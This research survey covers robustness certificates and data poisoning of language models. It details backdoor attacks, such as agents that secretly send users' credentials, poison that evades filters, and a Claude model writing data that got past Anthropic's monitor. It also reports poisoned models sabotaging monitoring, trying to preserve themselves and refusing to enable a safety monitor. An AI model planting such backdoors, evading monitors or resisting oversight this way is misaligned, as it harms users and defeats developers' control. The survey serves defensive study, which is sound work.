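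With 14 features, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius 3.7 times the limit on each feature to cover every allowed change, compared with 388 times for an ImageNet picture. Li's threat model lets an attacker move each feature by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale. On two datasets, between 55% and 100% of the traffic samples were both correctly classified and certified against all such changes. On a third, which records traffic from internet-connected devices, the figure was under 4%. The models gave unstable answers on noisy versions of this traffic, and the results rose to 76% and 69% after Li trained with more noisy copies.

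The tests used only 120 to 168 samples per dataset. The certificates also leave out features that an intruder can influence indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions. Each vote used 200 noisy copies because language models are slow to run. That number of copies limits the radius to about 0.46 when σ is 0.25, which was enough for this budget.

### Guarantees that hold on average

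*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes giving up the guarantee for each input in exchange for speed. Its method, ProxC, replaces most of the vote with a quick check, such as whether the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. ProxC uses a sample of ordinary inputs to set the threshold so that false approvals stay below a chosen limit. A false approval occurs when the check accepts an input after an attack has changed its label.

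On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. ProxC approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. The limit on false approvals was 5%, and the measured error was 2.29%. Another version runs the full vote whenever the quick check rejects an image. It approved 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs, but its guarantee also holds only on average.

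The guarantee is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it does not apply to any particular input or class. If stop signs make up 1% of the images a car's classifier receives, an attacker could change the label of every one and the check could approve every wrong label, yet false approvals would still be well below 5%. The guarantee also holds only if the images, before any attack, resemble the sample used to set the threshold. ProxC could suit a service that needs to limit its total losses from attacks, such as a filter for spam images, but it is a poor fit for systems where an attacker gains a lot from a single chosen target.

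### Gaps between the proof and the program

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates issued by a formally verified program. Someone who controls a network's weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. To prevent this, Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and includes it in the proof. Rounding errors matter more as developers use coarser arithmetic to save time. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits.

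Small changes to the voting procedure can also invalidate the formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. Suppose a system with two labels keeps one copy in ten, and one label wins 90% of those. Putting 0.9 into the formula with σ at 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. This is too large because the attacker can change which copies the system keeps, and the formula does not account for that. Of all the copies, the label won only 9% and its rival 1%, which supports a radius of about 0.25. Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside radii calculated from the kept copies alone, in a filter that other researchers had released.

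### Do small certificates matter?

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on all of them. Certified accuracy corrects for this by counting only certified answers that are also correct, but measuring it requires correct labels, which a deployed system does not have.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". An attacked image can have a valid certificate, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input. Users who hear "guaranteed" may drop other precautions. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that publishing certificates can help attackers, because they can use a radius to rule out changes in their search. An operator can avoid that by keeping the radii private.

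The objection about attacked images depends on whether the attacker stays within the budget. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 0.3 and the system certifies the altered version at radius 0.5. The original image lies inside that radius, so the model must give both the same label, and the attack has not changed it. If the attacker moved the image by 0.8, the original would lie outside the radius, and the certificate could be valid even if the attack had changed the label. The objection is strong for photographs, because an attacker can easily exceed today's radii with changes that people would hardly notice. It is weaker for Li's network traffic, where the certified radius often covered the whole assumed budget.

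*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is worthwhile because critical systems must at least resist small changes, even though real attackers have other options. A medical classifier whose diagnosis depends on invisible differences in a scan is hard to trust, even if no one attacks it. But a missing certificate does not prove that the model fails this requirement, because the proof may be too loose. If a hospital used LipNeXt at radius 1 and sent every uncertified image to a doctor, doctors would have to review most of the images.

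A better attack can lower the accuracy measured in a test, but it cannot lower a certified accuracy if the proof and the software are sound. A certificate is most useful when its budget matches a real limit on the attacker, such as a fixed set of packet fields or, for data poisoning, a number of corrupted training examples. For a road sign, a developer would learn more from an adaptive test with stickers than from a proof about changes smaller than one brightness step.

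## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, no matter how much clean text the model is trained on, but a more harmful backdoor has needed far more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the backdoor has to survive the developer's later training.

### Where poison can enter

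Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage can use data from outsiders. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example conversations, some of which contractors may have written. Developers also collect preference data by asking people to choose the better of two answers, then train the model to favour the chosen answers. Someone paid to make these choices could pick the harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoors, describes work in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data led to harmful behaviour.

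Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has to trust its publisher, who controlled at least the last round of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, they carry out the user's request but also send the user's credentials to the attacker. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and their replies didn't mention it. For poisoned versions of the larger model, the average score across 18 benchmarks was within a point of the original's, so comparing scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

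### Why a rare trigger is easy to learn

A model can learn a rare trigger from few examples because nothing in the clean data contradicts them. For example, a logistic model like the earlier cat-and-dog classifier could take features of a text as inputs and compute a score that gives the probability of writing gibberish. One feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts a weight only when its feature is present, so clean documents leave the trigger's weight unchanged and each poisoned document raises it a little.

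Suppose a model gives ordinary text a score of −6, which means a 0.25% chance of gibberish. Each poisoned document raises the trigger's weight by up to 0.05, and by less as the model's error shrinks. After 100 poisoned documents, the trigger produces gibberish about 22% of the time, and after 250, about 83%. These rates are the same whether the training set also holds a million clean documents or a billion. Text without the trigger keeps its 0.25% chance, because the model multiplies the trigger's weight by zero when the trigger is absent.

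Real networks use the same parameters for many features, so clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor. The reasoning also applies only to behaviour tied to a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) instead measured the damage to a model's general quality and found that it grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. More clean data should therefore reduce general damage.

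### Tampering with web-scale datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for ten public image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. These datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

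The researchers bought a few expired domains from each list, served no images and counted the requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time.

Wikipedia had a different weakness. It publishes a copy of all its articles for bulk download twice a month, and the program that made the copy went through them in a predictable order. An attacker could make a false edit shortly before the program reached an article, and the edit would stay in the copy even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% of articles across 35 other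 languages. They made no edits themselves, and bans or editing limits would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

After the researchers' warning, six of the ten image datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers added a matching check to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack for anyone who uses it, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had removed any vandalism. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change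 to the copying.

### The 250-document result

In earlier pretraining experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could insert. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share.

They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. Training each of the 24 combinations three times produced 72 models.

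The trigger phrase made the models write gibberish, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure without further training. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is high when each next token is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

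The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in each training set gives the poisoned share.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
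| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 40 from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, a switch from English to German, when they resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples.

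No published pretraining test seems to have used a model above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. The flat trend up to that size gives some reason to expect that a larger training set won't protect them, but that expectation is an extrapolation.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A curve they fitted to the results implies that the attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time with 1,000 clean examples, and about 34 with 100,000. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to switch to German, and the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset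 size.

The number of poisoned samples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth. The number also depends on the trigger and the behaviour the attacker wants. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used input length as the trigger, reports about 91% success with 90 poisoned samples on a 4-billion-parameter model.

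A credential-stealing backdoor took more poisoned examples. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed one with fewer than 750, and the backdoor became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A developer therefore can't treat 250, or any other single number, as a safe limit on poisoned examples.

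Clean data can help the attacker by teaching the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Pallakonda and colleagues installed 36 backdoors using no more poisoned than clean examples, and 31 of them fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 installed using more poisoned than clean examples, only 7 did, and a backdoor that fires without its trigger is easier to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen the backdoor. Its explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the behaviour to the task, while clean examples of the same task teach it to link the behaviour to the trigger. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor without removing it, so diluting poisoned data with clean data is an unreliable defence.

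### More harmful behaviour

An agent that obeys an attacker can do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 short documents.

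The most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, and the rate on a single try was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other material, those rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. For the file path, the rate within 32 tries rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

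With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run. These documents averaged only 200 tokens, about an eighth of the length of those in the gibberish result, so the comparison is not quite fair. But 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, and they achieved at most 1.4% success within 32 tries. This behaviour evidently takes much more poisoned text to produce than gibberish does.

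It is unclear whether this also follows a fixed count. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% on the middle-sized model, trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% on the largest, trained on 100 billion. Each result came from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely.

### From web page to training set

An attacker who posts 250 documents online can't count on a developer training on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under other people's web pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web crawl. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they planted, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is

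0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about 4% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who targeted only those pages would need roughly 6,300 attempts, provided the crawler visited them all.

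These figures are rough. Graf and colleagues planted the comments in stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so they didn't measure how many sites would block automated posts. They tested one publicly documented set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter. The comments also averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the 250 long documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The two numbers are therefore less comparable than the estimate assumes.

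The content of the poisoned text also matters, because some training pipelines have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Anthropic argues that getting access to training data was always a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

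### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish models after realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in the open model. However, this training targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but it does not show this.

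Other studies disagree about how much survives:

- **Gibberish.** In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a backdoor planted with 0.1% of the pretraining data still worked after fine-tuning and preference training. The TrojAI report adds that false beliefs and the theft of hidden prompts also persisted, but jailbreaks less so.
- **Harmful commands.** Hu and colleagues' largest agent had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after practice on computer tasks.
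- **Harmful answers.** *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.
- **Brand bias.** Graf and colleagues' poison raised a model's preference for one company over its rival by 19 points. After clean fine-tuning, the gain was 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones.

Safety training seems to work best on the behaviour it directly addresses. It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it tends to remove backdoors that produce harmful answers, but it may not affect a link between a file path and a command. The brand bias doesn't fit this explanation, but it had no trigger, so ordinary conversations may have overwritten it.

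### Cases outside the laboratory

The corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 is a proven case of poisoning in a public product, because the cause and the effect were both visible. Poisoning is much harder to prove in a model trained on web pages, because someone would have to show that an attacker planted the material, that it reached the training data and that it changed the model's behaviour.

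Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. In one dataset, only one sizeable domain had both changed owners and begun to serve different images, and its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed, but none of the few thousand domains they examined looked malicious. The search covered two image datasets and is several years old, so it gives little information about text or recent attacks.

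A web page written to influence future models counts only as attempted poisoning until someone shows that it changed a model. If a chatbot that can search the web repeats the page's claims, that is weak evidence of poisoning, because it may have just read the page. The lack of proven attacks on web-trained models is also weak evidence that none has succeeded. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as the clean model on general tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3%, and few companies let outsiders inspect their training data, so a working backdoor could go unnoticed until someone used the trigger.

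## Can poisoned data be found and removed?

Developers can find and remove crudely poisoned data, such as examples that all repeat an odd trigger phrase. In 2026, however, researchers created poisoned data that got past even filters given a full description of the attack. Tests for backdoors in finished models have improved, but most of the evidence that they work comes from small models in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

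### Records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each training file came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. It can also include a hash of each file, which some image datasets now publish. Singh and colleagues link data and model poisoning to two long-known software weaknesses: failing to check that data is authentic, and failing to verify digital signatures properly. The familiar remedy is for the supplier to sign the dataset and for the buyer's software to reject any copy whose signature doesn't match.

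These checks only detect changes made after someone computed the hash or signed the file. They therefore stop the expired-domain attack, but they don't help if the attacker's comment was already on a web page when the crawler arrived, or if the supplier poisoned the data before signing it.

Records of where training data came from help most once a developer has found a problem. If a backdoor turns out to come from one contractor's examples, the developer can drop everything that contractor supplied and retrain. For web text, the record may be only an address and a date, which give little idea of who wrote the text.

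### Filtering before training

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so an attacker who posts the same page 250 times may get only one copy into the training set. This only works if the attacker repeats whole passages. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had different text around the same short trigger, so ordinary deduplication would probably have kept them.

Other filters examine what the examples contain. A word-frequency filter flags examples with words that are far more common in the new dataset than in a trusted one. A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes screening as one of several defences that AI developers rely on. Anthropic, which published the work, uses such monitors in production.

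Both filters work well against older attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran them on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick", and each filter caught every poisoned example. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the language-model judge flagged 6%. Losing 6% of the clean examples in a fine-tuning set does little harm, so a developer can use a strict filter at this stage.

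### Poison that passes the filters

Draganov and colleagues then tested poison with no suspicious words. A model instructed to favour one subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, wrote short answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers deleted any answer that referred to the subject. They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the subject. The table shows how often the poisoned models named it, averaged over four subjects.

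| Defence | Share of poison flagged | GPT-4.1 names the subject | GPT-4.1 Mini names the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of examples | | 57% | 60% |
| Word filter | 4.1–5.1% | 56% | 63% |
| Word filter with a clean copy of the dataset | 4.3–5.4% | 60% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 59% | 54% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4–5.8% | 52% | 50% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | | 39% | 33% |

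On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither could distinguish the poison from ordinary answers. Rewriting was more effective, cutting the average rate by about 30% on GPT-4.1 and 45% on GPT-4.1 Mini. However, for one subject the rate on GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 36% to 52%. Five more defences failed on GPT-4.1 Mini, although one of them, a classifier trained on samples of the poison, stopped the attack for one of the four subjects.

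This attack requires far more control over the data than planting 250 web pages. The datasets in the main tests contained only poisoned examples. In a smaller test, success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The most plausible attacker is therefore someone who supplies much of a fine-tuning set, and checking the supplier may help more than filtering the data.

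The attack in *CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) needed a smaller share of poisoned data and has no fixed trigger. It teaches a model to treat ordinary sentences as coded commands, so a web page's remark about a fungus can stand for an instruction to search a database. Word counts look normal, and paraphrasing the remark preserves the meaning that carries the command.

Shao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data in most tests, but the attack kept 90% of its effect when they poisoned only 1%. Across five models, its highest success rate was 93% after defences against backdoors and 98% after defences against prompt injection.

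### An automated attack on a data monitor

Balcells Obeso and colleagues asked a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each dataset could have up to 5,000 examples, and it failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total, so the limit for a full-size dataset was 2%.

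The researchers fine-tuned the small model on each dataset and tested whether it would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or plant flaws in a program. With enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed with very few flagged examples and caused broader misalignment than the datasets known from research. Most of the data was fiction and role-play. Each answer was acceptable by itself, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples. One model refused to switch on a safety monitor after training on questions and answers about beekeeping.

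Developers can't simply exclude fiction, because creative writing is a normal part of training data. The test favoured the attacker, who had full access to the monitor and did not have to imitate real training data. However, the misalignment may not be specific to the small model. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic reproduced it in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

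### Testing a batch of data by itself

A developer could fine-tune a small model on each new batch of data and check whether it misbehaves, instead of reading the examples. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that this test can miss a backdoor, in this case one that makes a model answer in German when a prompt contains a trigger. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not activate the backdoor.

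The same thing happened with a more harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its tasks were graded, and they all carried a system prompt that asked for this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean answers to similar tasks made up four-fifths of the training set, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but under an ordinary prompt it was only 4.5%. A tester who trained a model on the poisoned examples alone, or used only ordinary prompts, would have found little wrong.

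These experiments used small models and mostly tested fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether pretraining has the same problem. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When maths problems replaced the similar tasks, the misalignment rate was 6.0%. Even so, developers should test a model trained on the final mixture as well as models trained on each batch.

*Homeopathic Learning* also proposes removing tags and templates that reveal an example's source before mixing datasets, because a model could learn to use them as triggers. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Developers who try it would need to keep provenance records separate from the training text. A model could learn such triggers even without an attacker, for instance when a developer trains it on the outputs of several specialist models and one of those has an unintended trait.

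### Limiting the influence of each example

During training, a developer can cap how far any single example moves the model's parameters. In the earlier logistic example, each poisoned document raised the trigger's weight by up to 0.05, and about 140 documents gave the trigger an even chance of producing gibberish. With a cap of 0.01, the attacker would need 600. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, smaller updates also raised the number of poisoned examples needed.

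The cap also slows the learning of rare but legitimate facts, and an attacker who can plant 140 pages may well be able to plant 600. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes another approach, in which the training program selects the examples that seem most reliable, for example by discarding those whose loss stays high. Discarding them helps against wrong labels, but probably not against Draganov and colleagues' poison, which consists of ordinary answers. No leading developer seems to have said publicly that it uses either approach against poisoning in its main models.

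### Scanning the finished model

Guessing a trigger by trying every possibility is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a contest in which gradient-based search recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a baseline of random sentences.

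Newer methods look for side effects of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), this scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then checks the model's outputs and attention for signs that the text contains a trigger.

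Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorisation. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't acquire the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and inspect the ones where their internal activity differs most.

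Khilar's method analyses the suspect model's parameters without running the model. It subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the results with those from several clean fine-tuned models. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary.

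None of these methods requires the tester to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Clean models needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion | None | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models |
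| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly 7 billion | One public model | Prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models | Ranks prompts and gives no yes-or-no verdict |
| Khilar | About 360 million | The original model and about five fine-tuned versions | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |

The tests included too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. With no errors on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, and with no errors on six it could be as high as 39%. Khilar's method also flagged two of the six clean models until a correction for differences in training removed the errors.

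Detection depends on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's 36 successes all involved backdoors with one fixed output. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than by a set phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

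Their own test was not completely blind either. They generated its 518 groups of prompts without telling the generator about any backdoor, but added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A real tester whose prompts were all unrelated to the trigger would learn much less.

These methods also have to work against an attacker who knows about them. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's, and could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own method and tried only one type of attack. Khilar added the detection score to the attacker's training objective, which penalised detectable triggers. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

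Model size is another obstacle. Khilar cites work in which a method that classifies models from their parameters separated them perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Leading models are much larger. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, although the proofs assume that the attacker writes the parameters directly.

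### Questioning and monitoring the model

Outsiders who can only send prompts have fewer options. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every test of the models with a constant bias, but also in 30% of tests of the clean model. It was much worse at detecting the bias when it appeared only with a trigger.

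*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. This exposed a trigger in 2.16% of runs across six open-weight models, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. Neither method found anything in one of the six models. There were two false alarms in 1,185 runs on clean models. At that rate, 200 runs on a clean model would have about a 29% chance of producing at least one, so a person would need to check each alarm.

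A backdoor is easier to detect while it is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests, even without examples of the trigger.

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small "draft" model that many services already run to save time by guessing the main model's next tokens. A clean draft model has trouble predicting backdoored answers, so unusually many wrong guesses raise an alarm. At most 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal by this measure. The check may fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if a developer trained both models on the same poisoned data.

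### Removing a backdoor

Finding a trigger doesn't show which parameters to repair. Khilar restored the original value of every parameter the scan had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar problem in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress the response.

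Further training can help. *BackFlush* (2026) reduced attack success from 95–99% to below 1% without knowing the trigger. One version left the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while another largely avoided this. The triggers were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, so the result may not carry over to backdoors triggered by meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a backdoor made the model better at hiding its trigger. If the developer knows where the poison came from, retraining without that data is safer, but very expensive for a large model.

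### Do several imperfect checks add up?

Anthropic's monitor is one of several defences, so getting past it does not by itself put a misaligned model into use. Layering defences can help because an attacker who avoids one check may have to give something up or become more visible to another. Draganov and colleagues' results support this. Simple filters caught every example with an odd trigger word, and the poison that escaped them had to make up a large share of the dataset, which rules out most people who can only post on the web.

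A second check can also catch what the first missed. Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agents looked normal on standard benchmarks, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that monitoring the agents' tool calls, sampling unusual answers and auditing their parameters could each expose them.

Other results suggest that an extra layer may do little to hinder the attacker. Khilar's attacker avoided detection without weakening the backdoor. When half of the training set was poisoned, Draganov and colleagues' triggered version got past the data filters and made the later audits less effective. Layers also add false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, together they flag about 23%. Investigating a finished model takes far more work than discarding a few training examples.

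No published experiment seems to have tested a full series of checks, from data provenance to monitoring after deployment, against one well-resourced attacker. Current evidence supports combining checks to stop attackers with little access to the data, but there is much less evidence that this would stop a dishonest supplier who knows every check.

For agents, the permission limits described earlier add protection that doesn't depend on finding the poison, but they don't help when a backdoor causes harm through the answer itself, such as biased advice or a flaw in a program.

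## Can resistance to poisoning be proved?

A developer can prove that a limited number of poisoned examples did not change a model's answer, without finding any of them. Such proofs exist for classifiers and for some fine-tuning of language models. They do not cover pretraining, and they assume that the person training the model is honest.

### Voting across shards

Levine and Feizi set out the best-known method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). It works as follows.

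1. A program divides the training set into shards. It picks each example's shard from a hash of that example alone.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
3. For each new input, every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one shard, and so at most one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up shortens the lead by two, so k changes shorten it by at most 2k. The answer is therefore safe against k changes if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1.

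Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5, a lead of 10. Four changes could bring the vote to 11 to 9, which leaves the winner unchanged. Five could produce a tie at 10 to 10. The rule gives the same result, since 2 × 4 + 1 is 9 and 2 × 5 + 1 is 11, so the vote certifies k = 4. (Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed order of labels, which raises the certificate to five if that order favours the winner.)

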